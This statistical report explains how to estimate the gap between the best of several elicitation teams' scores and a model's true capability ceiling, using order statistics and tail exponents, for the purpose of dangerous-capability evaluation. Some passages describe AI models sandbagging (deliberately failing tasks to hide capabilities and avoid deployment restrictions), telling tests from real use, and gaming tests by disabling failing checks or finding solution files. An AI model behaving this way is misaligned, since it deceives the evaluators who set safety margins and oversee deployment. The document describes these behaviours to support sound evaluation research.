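# How far the best of several elicitation teams falls short of an AI model's ceiling

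## What is being asked and the terms it needs

Elicitation is the work of getting the highest performance out of a trained AI model. When several teams do this separately on the same model, their scores differ, sometimes by a lot. The highest score is a lower bound on what the model can do, since a better team might have scored higher. Estimating how much higher is a statistical problem, similar to the one engineers face when they estimate the highest flood a river can produce from a short record of yearly peaks.

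### Elicitation and harnesses

A trained model is a fixed set of numbers that turns input text into output text. How well it does a task depends heavily on what people build around it. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the common techniques. A team can write prompts that push the model to plan or to break a task into parts. It can give the model a command line, a Python interpreter or internet access, generate many answers and keep the best, or have several copies of the model criticise one another. Teams with enough access can also train the model further. AISI estimates that the improvement can match that from a five- to twentyfold increase in the computing power used for training.

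Most of this work goes into the harness (often called a scaffold), the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions and repeated attempts. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) describes the loop that a typical harness runs. It assembles a prompt from the task description, the list of tools and the record of what has happened so far. It then interprets the model's output as a final answer, a request to use a tool, or invalid text. It runs the tool, handles errors, shortens the record when it grows too long, and stops after some number of steps. Someone has to design each of these steps, and each choice can raise or lower the model's score. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding harness. That 9.5-point gap is larger than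 the differences of 2 to 4 points between models that papers routinely present as meaningful advances.

A published score therefore mixes what the model can do with what the scaffold lets it do, according to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026). Holding the model fixed and varying the rest partly separates the two. *Harness-Bench* (2026) varies only the software. It runs each of ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks, then computes the standard deviation of each model's seven average scores. Competing teams produce the same kind of spread, but theirs reflects differences in skill, effort and ideas as well as software.

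### Why evaluators want the highest score

For many purposes, an average is the right measure. A company choosing a customer service model, for example, wants to know how the model usually behaves. But someone asking whether a model could help an attacker break into a power grid needs to know the best the model can do, because the attacker will keep the method that works and discard the rest.

A success in such tests is also stronger evidence than a failure. Barnett and Thiergart, in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), note that completing a task proves the model can do it, though the model may perform well beyond the measured level in real-world use. A failed test may only mean that nobody found the right prompt or tool. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that the reliability of a claim that a model cannot do something depends on how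 hard the testers tried to get the model to do it.

Official guidance takes the same view. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) commits the AI developers that sign it to use state-of-the-art elicitation that at least matches what the relevant misuse actors could manage. They must also bring in independent external evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or no qualified evaluator can be found. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, recommends maximising performance on the test tasks and then allowing for any gap between the evaluators' resources and a threat actor's. It also suggests a margin of safety between the measured risk and the risk expected in the world. Setting that margin requires some idea of how far the measured score falls short of the model's ceiling.

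The most recent guidance is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) from NAAIMES, a network of ten members including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. It warns that an evaluation without effective elicitation may significantly misestimate a model. It uses "elicitation" more broadly than the definition above, because an evaluator may want to bring out only a model's typical performance. It does not cover agents (models that use tools in a loop and decide for themselves how to proceed) or how to interpret results. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network's members intend to give agents particular attention in further guidance. None of these documents gives a rule for interpreting several teams' scores together.

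A high score is a lower bound on a model's capability only if the model earned it. NAAIMES describes models that search for benchmark answers online, disable failing tests or find solution files left in the testing environment. Teams can also overfit by tuning their prompts to the items that produce the final score. The guidance recommends tuning on one set of items, typically 70–80% of the total, and reporting the result on the remaining 20–30%. Luck is harder to remove. If a team's result would vary by several points between runs, the winning score is probably due in part to luck. The highest measured score therefore tends to overstate the winner's true performance, which statisticians call the winner's curse. This needs a separate correction, and until that is made, the scores here are treated as exact.

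### Team scores as draws from a distribution

Suppose an organiser fixes one AI model, one set of tasks and one budget of time and computing power. Each of n teams then works on the model and submits one result that counts, its team score. In the draws model, the scores X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ are independent draws from a single probability distribution F, where F(x) is the probability that a team of this kind scores x or less.

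"A team of this kind" needs a precise definition because it determines F. The population is hypothetical, since the organiser did not pick teams at random from a list. It consists of all the teams that the same recruitment, rules and prize might have brought in. A contest among graduate students with a free weekend samples a different F from a contest among professional security firms with two months. The definition should also state what access teams have to the model, because teams allowed to retrain it can do things that teams working through a web interface cannot.

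The other conditions can also fail without anyone noticing. According to NAAIMES, different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, so two teams using nominally the same model may not have equally capable versions. One team may submit a single run and another the best of twenty, unless the rules settle this beforehand. Teams are no longer independent when they copy each other. If all five competitors start from the same open-source harness and barely change it, the analyst learns little more from their five scores than from one.

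A weaker assumption is sometimes enough. Teams are exchangeable if, before anyone sees the scores, every ordering of them is equally likely (leaving ties aside). With five teams, each has a one in five chance of finishing in any given place. Independent draws from one distribution always have this property, but dependent scores can have it too. If five teams share a starter harness, its quality raises or lowers all their scores but doesn't make any one team more likely to win. Exchangeability fails if the organiser invites a team because of its reputation, or if the last team has read the write-ups of the first four.

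The running example for the methods that follow is invented. Five exchangeable teams worked on one model under the same rules and scored 52, 61, 66, 70 and 74 out of 100.

Scores sorted from lowest to highest are called order statistics, written X₍₁₎ ≤ X₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ X₍ₙ₎. In the example, X₍₁₎ is 52 and the best score, X₍₅₎, is 74. The best score is also called the maximum or top order statistic. The second-best score is 70, so the top-two gap is 4 points. The average is 64.6, but the rest of the report makes little use of it because the distance from the best score to the limit depends mainly on how F behaves near its upper end.

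That upper end is the ceiling, the highest score that any team of the kind being sampled could reach with this model. Formally, it is the smallest number c for which F(c) = 1. The shortfall is the ceiling minus the best score, c − X₍ₙ₎, and cannot be negative. It depends on which five teams were sampled, so the natural quantity to calculate is its average over all possible samples of five.

The best of a handful of teams can still fall well short of the ceiling. Suppose one in ten teams of this kind gets within 5 points of it. The chance that five independent teams all miss that range is then 0.9^5, or about 59%. With ten teams, it is still about 35%.

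### Three upper limits

People who say that a model "could score higher" may have any of three limits in mind.

The top of the scoring scale is a property of the test. In the example it is 100, so the shortfall is at most 26 points. This is often the only firm upper bound available. A perfect score may be impossible for any method, for instance because some answer keys are wrong. The test may also be too easy. Once strong models all score near 100, the test has saturated, and a ceiling of 100 is little evidence of what the model could do on harder tasks.

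The ceiling depends on both the model and the kind of team. A larger budget or a change in the rules can raise it while the model stays the same. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) notes that an agent may get stuck on a policy refusal, a CAPTCHA or an infrastructure failure unrelated to the capability under test, and that a person can clear such obstacles by hand when there are few tasks. Teams allowed to intervene this way have a higher ceiling than teams that are not.

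The best result that any method could get from the model, including methods nobody has invented, lies beyond the ceiling. If the scores are genuine, the quantities come in a fixed order. In the invented example, the best score might be 74, the ceiling 82, the best result by any method 93, and the top of the scale 100, but an analyst sees only the first and last of these.

Order statistics can help to estimate the 82 but have no bearing on the 93. Under the draws model, the probability of getting 52, 61, 66, 70 and 74 depends on F alone. Two AI models could have the same F even if one could reach 83 by some undiscovered method and the other 99, and the five scores would be equally probable for both. The same would be true of five hundred scores, so recruiting more teams of the same kind does not help to estimate the 93.

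The difference between those limits could be large if the model deliberately underperforms for every team, which researchers call sandbagging. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes one form, in which a model hides a dangerous capability to avoid restrictions on its deployment. Suppose a model deliberately fails a fifth of the tasks, whatever harness it runs in. No team can then score above 80. As more teams take part, their best scores bunch up just below 80, and the estimate of the ceiling becomes more precise. That estimate is correct, but it understates the model's ability because it excludes the tasks the model fails on purpose.

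Researchers deliberately build models that withhold ability in order to test elicitation methods. A password-locked model, for example, shows its full ability only when the prompt contains a certain string. A team that has the password samples from a different distribution of scores than teams without it. If retraining also unlocks the ability, and one team in fifty retrains the model, then the high scores belong to F and the ceiling includes them, though a sample of five teams will probably miss them. Withheld ability is missing from F only when no team of the kind being sampled would ever unlock it.

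Evidence of that has to come from elsewhere. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) surveys attempts to find it, which include monitoring a model's written reasoning and training probes to read its internal activity. The probes vary from model to model and generalise poorly across types of deception. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the *International AI Safety Report* that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

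A blind spot shared by all the teams has the same effect without any deception. Teams that read the same papers and use the same open-source tools may all lack a technique that somebody publishes next year. Shared blind spots account for part of the gap that NIST asks evaluators to allow for. A well-funded attacker with specialist knowledge draws from a different distribution, and evaluators cannot calculate its upper limit from their own scores.

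### What to ask of the five scores

Within these limits, an analyst with the scores 52, 61, 66, 70 and 74 has three questions to answer:

- How likely is a sixth team to score above 74?
- By how much would a sixth team raise the best score on average? This is the expected gain, and it counts a team that fails to beat 74 as a gain of zero. If a sixth team had a 20% chance of beating 74, and beat it by 5 points on average when it did, the expected gain would be 1 point.
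- How far above 74 is the ceiling?

The questions get harder in that order. Exchangeability is almost enough to answer the first. The second also depends on the size of the improvements, and therefore on how the scores are spaced near the top. The third depends on the shape of F above 74, where there are no scores, so any answer narrower than "between 0 and 26 points" requires an assumption about how rare near-ceiling teams are.

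## Calculating the expected shortfall when the spread of team scores is known

This section assumes that the analyst knows F, the distribution that the team scores come from, although an analyst with five scores would not know it in practice. When F is known, the analyst can calculate the expected shortfall for any number of teams without estimating anything, and the calculation shows which features of F matter. It requires the full draws model, including independence, because exchangeability alone is too weak.

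### The distribution of the best score

The best of n scores is at or below some value s only if all n scores are. One team scores s or less with probability F(s). Since the teams are independent, the probability that all of them do is F(s) multiplied by itself n times:

P(best score ≤ s) = F(s)^n

With F(s) = 0.9 and n = 5, this gives the 59% chance calculated earlier that all five teams finish more than 5 points below the ceiling.

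*Show Your Work with Confidence* (Lourie, Cho and He, 2023) applies the same formula to the random search for hyperparameters, which are the settings people choose when training a neural network, such as the learning rate and the batch size. In this common method, they try random combinations of settings and keep the one that scores best. Each combination corresponds to a team, and F is the distribution of scores over all the combinations that the search might draw. Independence is easier to defend there than in a contest, because a computer draws each combination without reference to the others.

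### From the distribution to the average shortfall

Picture the scoring scale as a line that ends at the ceiling c, and cut the line into many short steps. The shortfall is the total length of the steps that lie above the best score. A step at height s lies above the best score if all n teams scored below s, which has probability F(s)^n. On average, then, the step contributes its own length times F(s)^n. Adding up all the steps gives an integral:

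expected shortfall = ∫ F(s)^n ds, from the lowest possible score L to the ceiling c

Suppose each team scores 60, 70 or 80 with equal probability, so that F is 1/3 between 60 and 70 and 2/3 between 70 and 80. For two teams, the formula gives an expected shortfall of 10 × (1/3)² + 10 × (2/3)², or about 5.6 points. We can check this by counting cases. The higher of the two scores is 60 with probability 1/9, 70 with probability 3/9 and 80 with probability 5/9, so the average shortfall from 80 is (20 × 1 + 10 × 3 + 0 × 5)/9, which is also about 5.6 points.

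The formula also gives the expected gain from one more team, which is the expected shortfall with n teams minus the expected shortfall with n + 1:

expected gain = ∫ F(s)^n (1 − F(s)) ds

The integrand is the probability that the first n teams all score below s and the new team scores above it. *On sequences of expected maxima and expected ranges* (Papadatos, 2016) shows that, if scores vary at all, the gains are always positive and shrink as n grows. So a tenth team adds less, on average, than a ninth, whatever the shape of F, but how quickly the gains shrink depends on that shape.

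### Scores spread evenly up to the ceiling

The simplest shape is the uniform distribution, in which a team is equally likely to score anywhere between L and c. Write w for the width of that range, c − L. Then F(s) = (s − L)/w, which rises in a straight line from 0 to 1. Measuring scores as a fraction u of the way up the range turns the integral into w times the integral of u^n from 0 to 1, and so

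expected shortfall = w/(n + 1)

If team scores are spread evenly over a range, the expected shortfall is 25% of the range's width with three teams, 16.7% with five, and 9.1% with ten. For scores from 42 to 82, the width is 40 points, so the expected shortfalls are 10, 6.7 and 3.6 points.

The same result follows without calculus. Five points placed at random on a line divide it into six pieces, which by symmetry have the same average length. The shortfall is the piece above the highest point, so it averages a sixth of the line.

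The lower half of the range barely affects these numbers. With five teams it accounts for only 1.6% of the integral, because the best of five rarely scores that low. An analyst can therefore be quite wrong about the weakest teams' scores and still get the expected shortfall nearly right, whereas an error about the top of the range changes the result much more.

### Allowing near-ceiling teams to be rare or common

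If we use the uniform distribution, we assume that 10% of teams are skilled enough to score within the top tenth of the range. Many more may do so if the best techniques are well known, but very few will if getting close to the ceiling takes several separate insights.

A single extra number covers both cases. Suppose that the share of teams within distance t of the ceiling is

(t/w)^a, for t between 0 and w

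The number a is the tail exponent. When a = 1, the distribution is uniform. When a = 2, halving the distance from the ceiling leaves a quarter as many teams within that distance, and 1% of teams are in the top tenth of the range. When a = 4, that share is 0.01%. When a is below 1, teams are crowded near the ceiling, and with a = 0.5 about 32% of them are in the top tenth.

The rule is less arbitrary than it may look, because *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (Lourie, He and Cho, 2025) derives the same family for random hyperparameter search, where the exponent is half the effective number of hyperparameters.

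The integral has an exact solution for this family. Let x be the distance from the ceiling as a fraction of the width, so that F at that point is 1 − x^a, and let Iₙ be the expected shortfall as a fraction of the width. The integral formula becomes

Iₙ = ∫ (1 − x^a)^n dx, from 0 to 1

Integrating by parts gives

Iₙ = n × a × ∫ x^a (1 − x^a)^(n−1) dx

The next step is to rewrite the factor x^a as 1 − (1 − x^a). The right-hand side then splits into two integrals of the kind we started with, and equals n × a × (Iₙ₋₁ − Iₙ). Solving for Iₙ leaves

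Iₙ = Iₙ₋₁ × n/(n + 1/a)

With no teams at all the formula gives I₀ = 1, the whole width. Applying the step n times from there gives the result:

expected shortfall = w × 1/(1 + 1/a) × 2/(2 + 1/a) × … × n/(n + 1/a)

For three teams and a = 2, the expected shortfall is w × 2/3 × 4/5 × 6/7, or 0.457 of the width. Each factor is the effect of adding one team, with the kth team reducing the expected shortfall by a fraction 1/(ak + 1). The fifth team therefore reduces it by 29% when a = 0.5, 17% when a = 1 and 5% when a = 4.

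The table gives the expected shortfall as a share of the width. The last column gives the smallest number of teams that would halve the five-team shortfall.

| Tail exponent a | Teams in the top tenth of the range | 3 teams | 5 teams | 10 teams | Teams needed to halve the five-team shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32% | 0.100 | 0.048 | 0.015 | 8 |
| 1 (uniform) | 10% | 0.250 | 0.167 | 0.091 | 11 |
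| 2 | 1% | 0.457 | 0.369 | 0.270 | 23 |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.656 | 0.588 | 0.502 | 90 |

If the range is 40 points wide, the best of five teams falls short of the ceiling by an average of 2 points in the first row and 24 in the last. The exponent can matter more than the number of teams. For example, the best of ten teams with a = 4 falls further short, on average, than the best of three teams with a = 2.

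### How many teams it takes to halve the shortfall

For larger n, a short approximation can replace the long product. The quantity (1 − x^a)^n is then close to e^(−n x^a), and integrating that instead gives

expected shortfall ≈ w × Γ(1 + 1/a) × n^(−1/a)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. For the four exponents in the table, Γ(1 + 1/a) is 2, 1, 0.886 and 0.906, so it matters little unless a is below 1.

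The approximation is always too high. With a = 2, it is 12% too high for three teams, 7% for five and 4% for ten. With a = 0.5 and three teams, it is more than double the true value. For a handful of teams, the exact product is safer and takes only n multiplications.

The approximation still shows how the expected shortfall depends on the number of teams, n. Multiplying n by k divides the shortfall by k^(1/a), so halving it takes 2^a times as many teams. That is about 1.4 times as many when a = 0.5, twice as many when a = 1, four times as many when a = 2 and sixteen times as many when a = 4.

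With five teams at the start, this rule gives totals of 7, 10, 20 and 80, somewhat below the exact totals of 8, 11, 23 and 90 in the table. Going from five teams to ten cuts the expected shortfall by 45% if a = 1 but by only 15% if a = 4.

Livanos and Mehta (2024), in *Minimization I.I.D. Prophet Inequality via Extreme Value Theory*, prove a more general version of these results. They compare a person who sees offers one at a time and must accept or reject each on the spot with a "prophet" who sees every offer in advance and takes the best. The prophet's average result is therefore the expected best of n draws. They show that when n is large and F has a power tail below a finite ceiling, the expected shortfall is Γ(1 + 1/a) times the distance below the ceiling within which a share 1/n of all draws lies.

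This gives a rule of thumb that needs no integral. With ten teams, the expected shortfall is slightly less than the distance between the ceiling and the 90th percentile of scores among all such teams, as long as a is at least 1.

### How widely the power rule applies

The reason to expect a power tail comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies extremes such as floods and record temperatures. Its central theorem is the counterpart, for maxima, of the central limit theorem for averages. If the best of n independent draws from F, suitably shifted and rescaled, has a limiting distribution as n grows, that distribution belongs to one of three types, whatever F is.

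The shape parameter distinguishes the types. According to *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026), a positive value means a heavy upper tail, zero means a light one, and a negative value means a finite upper end. The negative type is the power-tail case, with a shape parameter of −1/a, which is −1 for the uniform distribution. According to the same paper, a large majority of well-known distributions satisfy the theorem's condition.

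The power rule is therefore a good starting point for an analyst who believes in a ceiling. It would fail if near-ceiling teams were so rare that their share shrank faster than any power of the distance to the ceiling. The shape parameter would then be zero even though a ceiling exists, and each halving of the shortfall would require multiplying the number of teams by a larger factor than the last.

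Real scores are also discrete. On a set of 50 tasks marked right or wrong, every score is a multiple of 2 percentage points, and some share p of teams may land exactly on the ceiling. The chance that none of n teams does so is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks much faster than a power of n once n is large. If p is 20%, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten teams reaches the ceiling, so the expected shortfall is small. The power-tail solution doesn't work for scores like these, though the integral formula is still correct.

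The power rule may describe only the strongest teams. In that case, the width w is the distance below the ceiling at which the rule would reach 100% of teams if it held that far down, rather than the worst team's actual distance. With a = 1 and ten teams, the shape of the rest of the distribution hardly matters, because the best score almost always falls near the top. But with a = 4 and five teams, the expected best score is in the lower half of the range, so the 0.588 in the table depends on the power rule holding across most of the distribution.

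### Distributions with no ceiling

The normal distribution, which many analysts would try first, has no upper limit, so both the ceiling and the expected shortfall are infinite. The expected best score is finite for any number of teams n, but it keeps rising without limit as n grows.

For a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, let φ(x) be the height of the bell curve at x and Φ(x) the probability of a value of x or less. The expected best of n draws is

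n × ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(n−1) dx, over all values of x

This integral has no simple general solution, so people evaluate it numerically or look it up. Teichroew (1956), in *Tables of Expected Values of Order Statistics and Products of Order Statistics*, published values to ten decimal places for samples of up to twenty. Some tables list the expected range, which is the best score minus the worst. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, points out that by symmetry the range is twice the expected best. Cook (2026), in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, gives ranges of 1.693, 2.326 and 3.078 for three, five and ten draws. Halving them puts the expected best score 0.85, 1.16 and 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. (Anyone who checks these against the table from the University of Washington will find 0.34628 for three draws, a misprint for 0.84628.)

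The expected best score rises slowly with the number of teams, n. Going from five teams to ten adds 0.38 standard deviations, and going from fifty to a hundred adds 0.26. For very large n, the expected best grows roughly like √(2 log n), where log is the natural logarithm. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a mathematics paper that uses this result in a proof, also gives that expression as an upper bound. The bound is loose when n is small. At n = 10 it is 2.15 standard deviations, while the true value is 1.54.

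The expected best score among a few teams is almost the same whether scores follow a normal or a uniform distribution. The next table compares one of each, both with a mean of 65 points and a standard deviation of 8, so the uniform distribution runs from 51.1 to 78.9.

| Number of teams | Expected best score, normal | Expected best score, uniform |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 71.8 | 71.9 |
| 5 | 74.3 | 74.2 |
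| 10 | 77.3 | 76.3 |
| 100 | 85.1 | 78.6 |

With five teams, the expected best scores under the uniform and normal distributions differ by a tenth of a point. But the uniform distribution has a ceiling less than 5 points above that best score, and the normal has no ceiling. Papadatos notes that the infinite sequence of expected best scores, for one team, two teams and so on, determines the distribution F uniquely. The first five terms clearly do not come close to determining it.

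Scores on a test with a maximum of 100 cannot be truly normally distributed, so an analyst might try to fix the model by cutting the curve off at 100. The share of teams within a small distance of this ceiling is then proportional to that distance, so a = 1. By the halving rule, the expected shortfall with ten teams should be about half that with five.

With the mean and standard deviation above, the expected shortfall falls only from 25.7 points to 22.7, about what a tail exponent of 5 would produce. Fewer than one team in 100,000 would score above 99, so ten teams almost never get near the region where a = 1 applies. For a small contest, the exponent should describe F over the distances from the ceiling that a few teams can reach, and it may be very different from the limiting exponent at the ceiling.

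### When the median is a better summary

The results so far are averages over many hypothetical repetitions of the contest, but an organiser usually runs it once. Partly for this reason, Lourie and colleagues recommend the median for their searches, since a search does better than the median half the time and worse half the time. An average is harder to interpret when the distribution is lopsided, because a few very poor outcomes can pull it well away from the typical one.

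The median is also easier to calculate. The best of n scores has an even chance of falling below m when F(m)^n = 1/2, so m is the score for which

F(m) = 0.5^(1/n)

The median best score of five teams is the 87th percentile of individual team scores, whatever the shape of F, because 0.5^(1/5) is 0.871. It is the 79th percentile for three teams and the 93rd for ten. In the power-tail family, the median shortfall for n teams is w × (1 − 0.5^(1/n))^(1/a).

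How much the choice between median and mean matters depends on the exponent a. With five teams and a = 2, the median shortfall is 0.360 of the width and the mean is 0.369, so either will do. With a = 1 they are 0.129 and 0.167. With a = 0.5 the median is 0.017 and the mean is 0.048, nearly three times as large, because the best team usually gets very close to the ceiling but the occasional contest in which all five teams do badly raises the mean. For normal scores the median and mean are close. The CBU statistics Wiki's *FAQ/eorder* gives an example with the best of three, where the median formula gives 0.82 standard deviations above the mean of F and the exact expected value is 0.85.

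The median has a further advantage when scores have no upper limit, as when the score is the money an agent earns in a simulated business. A tiny chance of an enormous score can then raise the expected best score by any amount. Lourie and colleagues point out that without a known limit, we can put confidence bounds on the median but not on the mean, unless we assume a particular kind of distribution. The problem is milder on a test marked out of 100, but their bounds for the mean are still wider than those for the median.

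The mean shortfall is a better guide than the median for deciding whether to pay for more teams, because the expected gain from a sixth team is exactly the drop in the expected shortfall. The median gain from a sixth team is zero, since a sixth team usually fails to beat the best of the first five, so a budget based on the median gain would never include another team.

Someone setting a safety margin may want neither summary, because half of all contests leave a shortfall larger than the median and a good many leave one larger than the mean. The same reasoning gives the shortfall that a contest exceeds with any chosen probability q:

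w × (1 − q^(1/n))^(1/a)

With five teams and scores distributed uniformly over a 40-point range, the median shortfall is 5.2 points and the mean is 6.7, but the shortfall exceeds 14.8 points in one contest in ten. If a = 2, it exceeds 24.3 points in one contest in ten.

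## Judging how rare near-ceiling teams are

The expected shortfall depends heavily on the tail exponent, but a handful of scores gives little help in choosing it.

In the running example, the best score (74) is 8 points above the median and the worst (52) is 14 points below it. A low exponent tends to produce this pattern, because it puts most teams near the ceiling and a few far below it. If the power rule holds over the whole range, five scores are at least this lopsided in 55% of contests when a = 0.5, in 30% when a = 1 and in 12% when a = 4. The scores are therefore weak evidence for a low exponent, but they don't rule out any of these three values.

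More scores improve the estimate only slowly. Pepelyshev, Zhigljavsky and Žilinskas (2018), in *Performance of global random search algorithms for large dimensions*, call estimating the exponent "notoriously difficult", even for a computer search that can draw far more points than any contest has teams. In large samples, having to estimate the exponent as well as the limit multiplies the mean squared error of the usual estimate of the limit by at least (a − 1)², or nine when a = 4.

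The top scores can also be close together when all of them are far below the ceiling. In one simulation, Pepelyshev and colleagues drew 1,000 random points from a 20-dimensional ball of radius 1 and measured how far each point lay in one direction, where the limit is 1. The best four points reached 0.644, 0.611, 0.605 and 0.602, and even the best of 100,000 points reached only 0.744. The exponent therefore has to come from knowledge of how the scores arise.

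### Counting the choices that matter

Lourie and colleagues derived the exponent for random hyperparameter search in 2025 by counting the choices that affect the score. Suppose that only one setting matters, x, scaled to run from −1 to 1, and that the score is 82 − 40x². The ceiling is then 82, at x = 0. A score within 10 points of the ceiling requires x between −0.5 and 0.5, which is half of all random draws. A score within 2.5 points requires x between −0.25 and 0.25, which is a quarter. Dividing the distance from the ceiling by four halves the share of draws, so the exponent is 0.5.

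If a second setting, y, has the same effect, the score is 82 − 40x² − 40y². The combinations of x and y that score within 10 points of the ceiling form a disc. With a third such setting, the combinations form a ball.

| Settings that matter | Draws within 10 points of the ceiling | Draws within 2.5 points | Tail exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 20% | 4.9% | 1 |
| 3 | 6.5% | 0.8% | 1.5 |

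The same steps work in general. The slope is zero at a smooth peak, so the score near it falls roughly with the square of the distance from it. If some settings matter more than others, the region within t points of the ceiling is an ellipsoid instead of a ball, but each of its radii still grows like √t. With d settings, its volume therefore grows like t^(d/2). Random draws from any smooth distribution are spread almost evenly close to the peak, so the share that lands in the region is proportional to its volume, which gives an exponent of d/2.

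Here d is the number of settings that affect the score near the peak, counting two settings as one if they matter only through their ratio. Lourie and colleagues call d the effective number of hyperparameters. Formally, it is the rank of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, at the optimum.

Peaks of other shapes give other exponents. *Blind Random Search with Noisy Measurements* (Zhou and Spall, 2026) uses a more general rule: the exponent is the number of dimensions, d, divided by the power with which the loss rises near its minimum. A flatter peak, where the score falls with the fourth power of the distance, halves the exponent. Pepelyshev and colleagues give an exponent of d, twice the value for a smooth peak, when the best settings lie at the edge of the allowed range and the score is still rising there in every setting. In elicitation, a token budget may work like this if using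 more tokens always helps, so that the best choice is to use the whole budget.

### How well the rule fits training runs

Lourie and colleagues tested the argument by training 1,024 models with random hyperparameters in each of three scenarios. The scenarios were training a small language model from scratch, fine-tuning the language model DeBERTaV3 to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and training the image classifier ResNet18 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They then fitted the power rule to the better scores, allowing for random variation between runs.

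The fitted curve stayed within the 95% confidence bands around the observed distribution. It covered 44% of the scores for the small language model, 57% for DeBERTaV3 and 34% for ResNet18. These shares are approximate because the researchers judged by eye where each fit should begin. Even so, the rule clearly describes much more than a small fraction of scores at the top.

DeBERTaV3 and its predecessor each had five varying hyperparameters but an effective number of only 1, giving an exponent of 0.5. Three ImageNet models of different generations each had seven varying hyperparameters but an effective number of only 2, giving an exponent of 1. Because models that shared a search space had the same effective number, Lourie and colleagues suggest that this number depends more on the hyperparameters than on the model.

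Later work complicates that conclusion. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 4 million to 268 million parameters and found that the effective number falls to one as models grow. They allowed no estimate below one, so the exponent for the larger models could be lower than 0.5. The share of random configurations within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss also rose, from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million.

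According to the same study, if 100 runs achieve some expected shortfall with two effective hyperparameters, about 14 runs achieve it with one, and about 858 with three.

For small samples, the more worrying result is that the rule sometimes covers little of the distribution. The researchers fitted it to as much as the best 50% of scores for the largest models, but only to the best 7–8% for the smallest. Five random draws all miss the top 8% about two times in three, so in most searches of that size, the fitted rule would not describe the best score.

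### Whether elicitation teams behave the same way

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of the tail exponent for elicitation teams. The argument about random search applies only partly to teams, because they work deliberately.

If each team tries 20 random configurations and submits its best, five teams try 100 between them, and the top score is the best of 100 draws. Close to the ceiling, the exponent stays the same, but near-ceiling teams become 20 times as common. With a = 1 and a 40-point range, the expected shortfall drops from 6.7 points to 0.4. Skilled teams do better than random trial and error because they learn from each attempt. They may all get so close to the best value of each smooth setting that their scores differ mainly because some teams thought of techniques that others did not.

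Copying can instead raise the exponent. The derivation assumes that teams are spread fairly evenly near the best settings. If everyone starts from the same published defaults and the best value lies elsewhere, few teams will be close to it. With one setting, if the density of teams near the best value is proportional to the distance from it, the exponent is 1 instead of 0.5.

Many elicitation choices are also discrete, such as whether to let the model check its own work. Lourie and colleagues handle discrete hyperparameters by treating each combination of options as having its own peak. Only the combinations with the highest peak matter in the limit, so discrete choices make near-ceiling draws rarer without changing the limiting exponent. But a contest with five teams may be far from that limit.

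Suppose instead that five techniques are worth 8 points each, that a team with all five reaches the ceiling, and that each team has a 20% chance of finding each technique, independently of the others. The best of three, five and ten teams then falls short of the ceiling by an average of 65%, 59% and 51% of the 40-point range. A power tail with a = 4 gives 66%, 59% and 50%. The two models give almost the same shortfalls for contests of this size, even though the first has no smooth peak and 0.03% of its teams reach the ceiling exactly.

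If each team has a 50% chance of finding each technique, the shortfalls drop to 32%, 25% and 17%, between those for a = 1 and a = 2. A high exponent is therefore reasonable when a top score requires several separate techniques that few teams know, and a low one when most teams know the techniques and differ mainly in tuning.

### What scores from different harnesses suggest

*Harness-Bench* publishes seven scores for each model, one per harness, and these are the nearest thing to data on how rare near-ceiling teams are. Under the power rule with a = 0.5, the average distance from the median of seven scores to the best is half the average distance to the worst. The two distances are equal when a = 1, and the distance to the best is about twice the distance to the worst when a = 4.

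For all ten models, the best score on the 274 general tasks is closer to the median than the worst score is. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, has a median of 71.2, a best score of 73.1 and a worst score of 66.5. This pattern suggests an exponent below 1, but the models are not independent samples, because they all ran in the same seven harnesses. One harness, Nanobot, produced the worst score for six of them.

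The pattern disappears on the 26 multimodal tasks, which involve images or other non-text material. For four of the seven models, the best score on these tasks is farther from the median than the worst score is. Qwen3.8-27B scored 69.0 in Claude Code and at most 55.9 in any other harness, as one would expect if good solutions were rare. With only 26 tasks and one run of each, luck may explain some of this.

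These harnesses also differ from competing teams because they are general-purpose products, such as Claude Code and Codex, that nobody tuned to get the highest score on this test. Their scores may cluster well below what a team working on this one test could reach, because they use the same standard techniques.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) gives a reason to take that possibility seriously. Changing the scaffold can change which tasks a model solves, even if neither scaffold is better overall. The paper reports an 84% probability that this task-by-task variation is larger between scaffolds than between models. A team that worked out which scaffold suits which task could therefore beat any one scaffold used alone, even if the scaffolds' total scores were nearly equal. If few teams would manage this, the exponent is high.

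A large gap between harnesses helps estimate the width of the range of scores, w, but the exponent depends on how scores are spread within that range, which the gap doesn't show. For example, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* cites differences of up to nearly 48 percentage points for a single model on SWE-bench Verified Mini, another software engineering test.

Prompts would be easier to study, because an evaluator can run hundreds of them on one model. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) proposes a method for estimating the distribution of a model's scores over a set of prompt templates from less than 5% of the possible evaluations. An organiser could use such a distribution to estimate an exponent for prompt wording. That exponent would cover only one of the choices teams make, and would probably be too low for a contest in which teams also build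 tools.

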